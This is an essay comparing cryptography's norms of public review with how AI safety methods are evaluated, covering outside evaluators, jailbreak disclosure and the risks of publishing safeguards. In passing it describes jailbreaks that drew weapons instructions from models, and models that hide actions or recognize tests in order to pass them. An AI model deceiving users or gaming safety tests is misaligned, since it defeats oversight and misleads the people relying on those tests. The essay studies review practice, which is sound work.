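An embedded reviewer can learn a lot from conversations with staff, who know which tests failed and which documents to ask for. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly, much as ISO's experts could report which questions about Speck NSA had declined to answer.

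OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, shortly before it signed these agreements. It announced the dismissals on 9 October 2026, citing a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

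The three researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't determine who is right without seeing the messages to METR and the rules that applied to them. A company may fairly dismiss someone who gives secrets to an outsider without permission, even if the outsider is a trusted evaluator. It would be much worse if OpenAI had punished the three for telling METR something it needed to know. In either case, other employees have seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute that, by Korbak's account, involved contact with an evaluator. Some will probably be more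 careful about what they tell the next evaluator, even about things they are allowed to discuss. OpenAI could reduce this caution by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives such employees limited protection. It prohibits large developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. The law does not include private evaluators such as METR among these recipients.

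### What governments require

The US government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Anthropic describes its main promise on outside checks as working with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards for the controls they might check are settled.

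OpenAI presents its four assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz considered that claim plausible. If the claim is right, a company can satisfy the accord with reviewers it has chosen, who look at only part of its work.

The safety chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers the most capable models, those that could cause harm on a very large scale. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators assess these models in addition to their own testing. They may skip this if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment, or if they searched early for suitable evaluators and could not find any. The developer appoints the evaluators. The code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused.

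The EU's AI Act legally requires developers to evaluate their most capable models but lets them do so internally. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules. If a developer's information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a large-scale risk, it can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can then order the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the European market, and it can fine developers that break the rules up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, the Act provides for a reviewer the developer did not choose and an authority that can act on the findings. These powers will be useful only if the Commission is willing to use them and can find enough experts.

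US state laws require disclosure more than outside review. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

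Congress could replace much of this. A draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked in October 2026. It would have overridden so many state laws that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was better than no bill.

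## Should AI safety methods face the same demand?

Cryptographers don't trust a new cipher until outsiders have tried hard to break it. AI safety has no such custom, and developers mostly decide how much outsiders see. Several writers on AI have borrowed from cryptography. *AI safety mindset*, an essay on how to think about ways AI could go wrong, quotes Phil Zimmermann, the inventor of the encryption program PGP. As a student in the early 1970s, Zimmermann devised a cipher that he thought no government could crack. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks, where breaking it was a simple homework exercise. Arbital's *Show me what you've broken* takes Schneier's advice that people who want to show they are competent should start by finding flaws in existing designs, and applies it to AI. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo from the Federation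 of American Scientists, proposes AI safety benchmarks modelled on NIST's encryption standards.

None of these works appears to mention Speck, and apparently nobody has applied the Speck episode to AI in print. The parallel between Speck and AI safety methods has therefore had no outside review, and it is stronger in some respects than in others.

### What counts as a break?

Cryptographers call a cipher broken even if the attack is far too slow to carry out. In *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning* (2021), Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers who re-tested the image-recognition defences, compared this standard with those of two other fields. He credited his figures to the computer scientist David Evans.

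| Field | How often attacks succeed against a good defence | Rate at which experts call it broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1 in 2¹²⁸ | 1 in 2¹²⁷ |
| Computer systems | 1 in 2³² (about 4 billion) | 1 in 2²⁰ (about a million) |
| Machine learning | 1 in 2 | Every time |

The figures are rough and five years old, but the contrast is fair. Cryptographers treat it as a failure if an attack's negligible chance of success doubles, while machine learning researchers were pleased if a defence stopped half the attacks. Carlini thought their field was where cryptography had been before Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical theory in the 1940s.

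Image recognition at least has a clear test, because a label is either right or wrong. In a later talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said he could find out within two days whether a defence for image recognition worked. He didn't think anyone could do this for a language model. A developer may want its model never to explain how to build a bomb, but nobody has a mathematical function that returns 1 whenever the model has explained this and 0 otherwise.

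Developers get around this by writing their own definitions, as Anthropic did for its bounties. Researchers can agree on whether someone has recovered a Speck key, but the developers' definitions differ, and some are secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that a flaw in the top category at one developer "might barely raise an eyebrow with another".

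Anyone may also try to break Speck on their own computer. But probing a commercial model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that the legal protections for security researchers may not cover this kind of testing. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

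Years of review may also be weaker evidence for an AI safety method than for a cipher. Speck is the same cipher today as in 2013, so 13 years of failed attacks all count in its favour. But a training method produces a different system each time a developer applies it to a new model, and a good record on the old model may not carry over. NIST says that a proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), by one of its own researchers, supports a change to continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. If so, a single vote like those ISO holds on ciphers could not settle whether a safety method works.

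### A margin, a rationale and a proof

AI's closest equivalent to a security margin is the time testers need to get past a safeguard. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, reports results from the institute, which tests frontier models for the government. Its testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, an increase of roughly 40 times. Each extra bit in a cipher's key doubles the attacker's work, so this increase is equivalent to adding a little over five bits.

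The institute's testers still got past every system in some way. Speck's margin consisted of rounds that no attack had reached, and by that standard all these systems had a margin of zero. Hours to a jailbreak measure how long a successful attack takes. That time depends on who is attacking, and it can fall sharply when someone automates the search, as Anthropic did in 2026.

A design rationale carries over to AI safety much better. *A perspective on AI safety*, an essay by a researcher who wants to bring cryptography's rigour to AI, calls it a recurring lesson of cryptography that a trial-and-error defence is hard to trust without a clear account of why it should hold. A developer could write such an account for any safety method, explaining why it should work, which attacks staff tried, how long they spent on each, and where they expect it to fail first. This wouldn't require releasing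 any model weights.

Nothing in AI corresponds to Adiantum's proof, which was useful because people already trusted AES and ChaCha and because "secure" had an exact meaning. AI has no component with a comparable record, and nobody has proved that a model made of well-behaved parts will behave well. Researchers have proved narrower things. Carlini's slides list "certified defenses" among the few ideas for image recognition that had not been broken. These guarantee that changing a picture by less than a certain amount will not alter the program's answer. Nobody has a similar guarantee for a property such as not deceiving users.

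### Review before reliance

Writers on AI disagree about how to act when the evidence is this much weaker than cryptography's. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University comes close to the cryptographers' rule. Navaie thinks researchers should examine every safety claim as though it were false and treat it as a guess until it has survived severe tests.

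His best argument is that no number of good results can prove a system safe, because safety means that the system will not do something even when someone pushes it to. Most AI research tries to show that a system can do something, and one good demonstration may be enough for that. A score of 99.9% on a safety test is less useful than a close look at the 0.1% of cases that failed. Developers also can't learn from the worst failures by letting them happen. Designers are poor judges of their own work, as Zimmermann found out.

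Navaie also checked how often researchers meet such a standard, in a pilot study of ten alignment papers:

| Practice | Papers out of ten |
|---|---|
| Discusses remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 |
| Reports worst-case results or results under attack | 4 |
| Meets the study's standard for openness | 1 |
| Cites an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its main claim | 0 |

Navaie scored the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. The test is also slightly unfair to new papers, since outsiders can't replicate a result before they have heard of it. Still, a cipher with no outside analysis would have had no chance of approval at ISO.

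Navaie's proposed code has four levels of disclosure, so that dangerous information and trade secrets don't have to be made public. Cryptography has firmer supporters of the strict rule that nobody should rely on a method until the public has been able to test it fully. Ashur, for example, preferred no encryption to Speck.

One objection to the strict rule is delay. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) estimates that designing and standardizing a new cipher takes five to ten years. AI developers replace their best models within months, so a review at that pace would end long after people had stopped using the model. Adiantum took only about 13 months from its first public description to Android 10, but it had a proof that sped up the process. The harm from waiting depends on what is delayed. If a developer holds back a safeguard for a model already in use, the public goes without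 protection, as buyers of cheap phones did in 2018. If it holds back a new model, people miss the model's benefits but lose no protection they already had, unless a less careful competitor takes the developer's place.

A shortage of qualified reviewers is harder to get around. According to a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had about $10 million a year in mid-2025, while its British counterpart started with £100 million. The memo suggests $67 million to $155 million a year for an expanded American centre. The number of methods to review is also growing. Anthropic has built AI agents that search the literature, propose a fix for one kind of misbehaviour, train a model with it for about half an hour on a single chip, and try again. It reports that the best fixes significantly reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour it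 tried. Human reviewers could not keep up if developers adopted many such fixes.

AI may also supply some of the missing reviewers. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tested five models on 191 problems about real ciphers and related schemes. The models found previously unreported weaknesses, including a mistake in a published security proof. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis, because the world is now choosing its post-quantum standards and may gain real confidence in the ones that survive.

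AI reviewers will probably help AI safety less than they help cryptography. If a model attacks a cipher and outputs a key, a person can test the key by decrypting something with it. A person can check a jailbreak in a similar way, by reading the harmful answer it produces. But nobody has a quick way to check a model's finding that a training method has made another model honest, and more machine-written reports won't provide one.

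### Does publishing a safeguard help attackers?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. An army can change a key in minutes, but it can't quickly change a machine it has issued to thousands of soldiers, and the enemy will eventually capture one. This rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is the main reason cryptographers publish their designs.

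An AI safeguard has no secret key, so a filter against weapons questions can block hostile users only by what it has learned to recognize in the text they send. If the developer published the filter itself, an attacker could try any number of phrasings on a private computer until one got through, and the developer would never see the attempts or close the attacker's account. A written description of the filter reveals much less. Developers can therefore follow part of the principle by testing a safeguard on the assumption that attackers know how it works, without releasing copies of it.

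Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the best general case for disclosing less when the danger is greater. They complain that AI researchers borrowed their views on openness from computer security without asking whether the same conditions held. Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders, because the maker can often fix it within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and users receive it automatically. Where fixes are slow or impossible, attackers may gain more. Knowledge about defence can also help attackers directly, since knowing how a detector works makes it easier to avoid. Shevlane and Dafoe expected openness to improve security less in AI than in software.

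They build on *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004), in which the legal scholar Peter Swire pointed out that armies don't publish maps of their minefields, because outsiders can teach them little about where to put the mines. Jeff Kaufman, who has experience in both computer security and biosecurity, compares the two fields in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (jefftk, 2023). He thinks full disclosure has been very good for software but would be dangerous in biology, where no company can release a fix for a virus and a specific remedy may take years.

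Much depends on how quickly developers can repair an AI safeguard. Google has said that blocking jailbreaks needs long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, saying that companies can usually block a jailbreak once they know about it. A company that runs a model on its own servers has less to fear from publication because it can change the filter for everyone overnight, but it can't repair an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

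AI developers have a reason for secrecy that cipher designers never had. Language models learn from text on the internet, including papers about how developers test them, and a model trained on a description of a test may recognize that test more easily. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing the method but keeping the specific questions private, or by publishing the questions only after it stops using them.

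These arguments justify some secrecy for some methods. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about people who would misuse research on purpose. That worry is serious for a weapons filter, whose training data may contain dangerous material. It is much weaker for a method that trains a model not to lie, because a criminal gains little from reading how to make a model honest. A single rule for both methods is hard to set because the weapons filter is better suited to public testing, having the clearer definition of a break, but there is also more reason to keep it secret.

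The practical problem with scaled review is that the developer usually decides how much review to allow. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, warns that companies may defeat the purpose of new state laws by calling information a trade secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give the example of Anthropic, which bars participants in its bounty programme for biological, chemical and nuclear jailbreaks from discussing their findings without its consent, even after it has fixed the problem. Its newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks has no confidentiality agreement, and participants may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

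The two writers think outside pressure explains the difference better than the size of the risk does, because Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to one of its models over its hacking ability. Kaufman's argument offers a more charitable explanation, since people can patch software but not their bodies. But it doesn't explain why testers must stay silent about biological jailbreaks that no longer work.

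Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose taking part of the decision away from developers through an independent clearing house. It would receive reports of jailbreaks, grade them by a public standard, warn every affected company and government, and let the finder publish after a limited delay. A centre at Carnegie Mellon University has done this for software flaws since 1988. The proposed clearing house would give reviewers a right to speak eventually, which would work better than either a permanent confidentiality agreement or immediate publication.

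### Adopt it now if the alternative is nothing

Biggers defended Speck in 2018 by pointing out that the alternative was no encryption at all. A similar argument applies when people are already using an AI model that lacks some protection. Even a half-tested filter will stop some attacks while a better one is being developed. The argument is in one respect stronger for filters than it was for Speck, because a company can replace a filter on its servers in a day, while a phone that has encrypted its storage with one cipher can't easily change to another.

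Few people defend early adoption of safety methods as a general rule. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker holds a view close to this, which the Astral Codex Ten post *Nicholas Decker in Hell* quotes. Decker was objecting to a proposal to pause AI development and spend the time on alignment research. He thinks such research won't find anything deep, because researchers need to work with the actual systems. He compares alignment to aviation safety, where people have no grand theory of why planes crash and make progress by fixing one small problem after another.

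Navaie uses aviation to argue the opposite. American regulators set manufacturers a design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and an airliner needs their approval before it carries passengers. Navaie doesn't propose a similar number for AI, where nobody has the accident statistics to support one. Both descriptions of aviation are correct, because investigators learn from each crash and the next airliner still has to be certified. Decker's argument is a good reason to test methods on real systems early and to keep correcting them after release, but not to skip the checks before release.

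A weak safeguard can also leave people worse off than none. This was hard to argue about Speck, because the phones would have gone on sale anyway, but an AI developer may release a dangerous model because it has a safeguard. The Federation of American Scientists notes that tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 could not rule out that it might help a novice make biological weapons, and that this led to extra safeguards. If a company would not have released such a model without the safeguards, a filter that fails has increased the danger.

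Sometimes the designer is also responsible for leaving people to choose between an unreviewed method and nothing. In 2018, an LWN reader complained that fanatics would rather have nothing than accept anything from the NSA. In *Reconsidering Speck*, smurf (2018) replied that the NSA could easily have answered questions about Speck openly but had not. An AI developer that says there is no time for review should likewise explain when it finished the method and whom it could have asked to review it since then.

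### Does it matter who designed the method?

In the same discussion, smurf described believing a cryptographer with good academic credentials, who had called NSA's design rationale hand-waving, over NSA, which had a long record of misleading people. Smurf admitted that this was no longer a technical argument.

It is still reasonable to consider a designer's interests when readers have to take the designer's word for something, such as which attacks the designer knows about or which results were left out. This is why NSA's record mattered for Speck. Readers can check a proof such as Adiantum's themselves, so a conflict of interest is not evidence about whether the proof is correct.

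Much of the evidence about AI safety methods still depends on trusting the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade the jailbreaks outsiders report to them, often by secret rules, even though they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. A company with that incentive may grade fairly, but outsiders can't check, so they are right to trust its published totals less. The same test applies to critics. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers and would probably get more work if they followed his advice. Readers can set that interest aside more easily, because they can check most of his complaint against the companies' published rules.

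A result can also be more believable when it goes against its author's interests, as when Google DeepMind staff helped publish disappointing results about their own sparse autoencoders.

### A precaution or a reason for release

A developer can add a safety method to other safeguards as an extra precaution, or cite it as a reason why a model is safe enough to release. If the method fails as an extra precaution, the developer has lost little because the other safeguards remain. But if the method was the reason for the release and it fails, the developer should not have released the model.

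Navaie argues that the standard of evidence should rise as the possible failure becomes more severe and harder to reverse. By that principle, how much review a method needs depends on what its developer claims for it as well as on the method itself. If the developer presents the method only as a precaution, modest outside review is enough, provided the method does no harm. A method offered as a reason to release a system needs reviewers whom the developer doesn't control and who have enough access to discover that the claim is wrong. Even then, they can only check the claim. Navaie says that following his code would not certify any AI system as safe, because no finite set of tests can cover everything people might ask a model to do.

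Google and Cloudflare used SIKE only as a precaution in 2019, alongside an established method. AI developers also combine safeguards, but they can't assume that those safeguards fail independently. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.25% of attacks. If they learned from similar data and have the same blind spots, both could miss up to 5%, in which case the second filter adds nothing. Safety tests can also share a weakness, since a model that recognizes when it is being tested could pass all of them for that reason alone.

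Precautions also become reasons for release without anyone deciding that they should. A company adds a method as an extra safeguard, gets used to it, and later relies on it when another safeguard weakens. Ashur feared that phone users would come to trust Speck in a similar way. A developer can guard against this by asking before each release whether it would still go ahead if the method did not work. If not, it is relying on the method, even if its documents call the method a precaution.

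### A lab that publishes the recipe but not the model

Suppose a lab trains its model to stop hiding its actions from users and publishes a paper that explains the training step by step. The model hid something in 80 of 1,000 test tasks before the training and in none afterwards. The lab keeps the training data and the model's weights private.

Even if the result is honest, a model with no failures in 1,000 tests could have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If customers gave it a million tasks a day, it could be hiding something in up to about 3,000 of them. This also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both. Outsiders can try the method on an open-weight model with their own data, as they did with deliberative alignment, but they won't learn from this whether the lab's own model has become more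 honest or just better at noticing tests.

Someone who wants public review before reliance would tell the lab that its paper is a promising start but that the lab can't yet count on the method. The lab could train a small open-weight model in the same way and release the data and the versions from before and after the training, without giving away its best model. Outsiders could then compare the two versions directly. They would still know little about the large model, and a strict believer in public review would want its weights as well. Releasing those would be very risky, because anyone who has a model's weights can train its safeguards away.

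Someone who wants review scaled to the danger would judge each withheld item separately. Shevlane and Dafoe note that researchers can publish basic results, detailed results, code, data, trained networks or easy-to-use tools, and that each helps different people. Here the weights of a powerful model are dangerous to publish, so the lab should show them only to chosen reviewers, who must be free to publish their verdict. The training data, which consists of examples of honest and dishonest behaviour at work, is unlikely to help a criminal, so the lab's reason for withholding it is probably commercial, and the lab should say so. If the paper had described a weapons filter, the lab would have had a much better reason to keep the data private.

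Someone who favours adoption first would apply the method at once, since people are already using a model that sometimes hides what it does. This is sensible if the training does no harm, which also needs checking. The model that OpenAI and Apollo Research trained in a similar way also became more likely to recognize a test. Such training could leave the dishonesty in place and make it harder to detect, which would be worse than not training the model. A weak cipher can't make a phone less secure in this way than it would be with no encryption. So the lab should at least measure how often the model notices tests before and after the training, and keep monitoring the model once customers are using it.

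Now suppose the lab wants to release a much more capable model and cites its 1,000 clean tests as evidence that the release is safe. Under public review it would have to wait, and under scaled review it would need independent reviewers with access to the new model, because the old results may not carry over. The argument for adopting first doesn't help the lab, because its customers can keep using the older model while the reviewers work.
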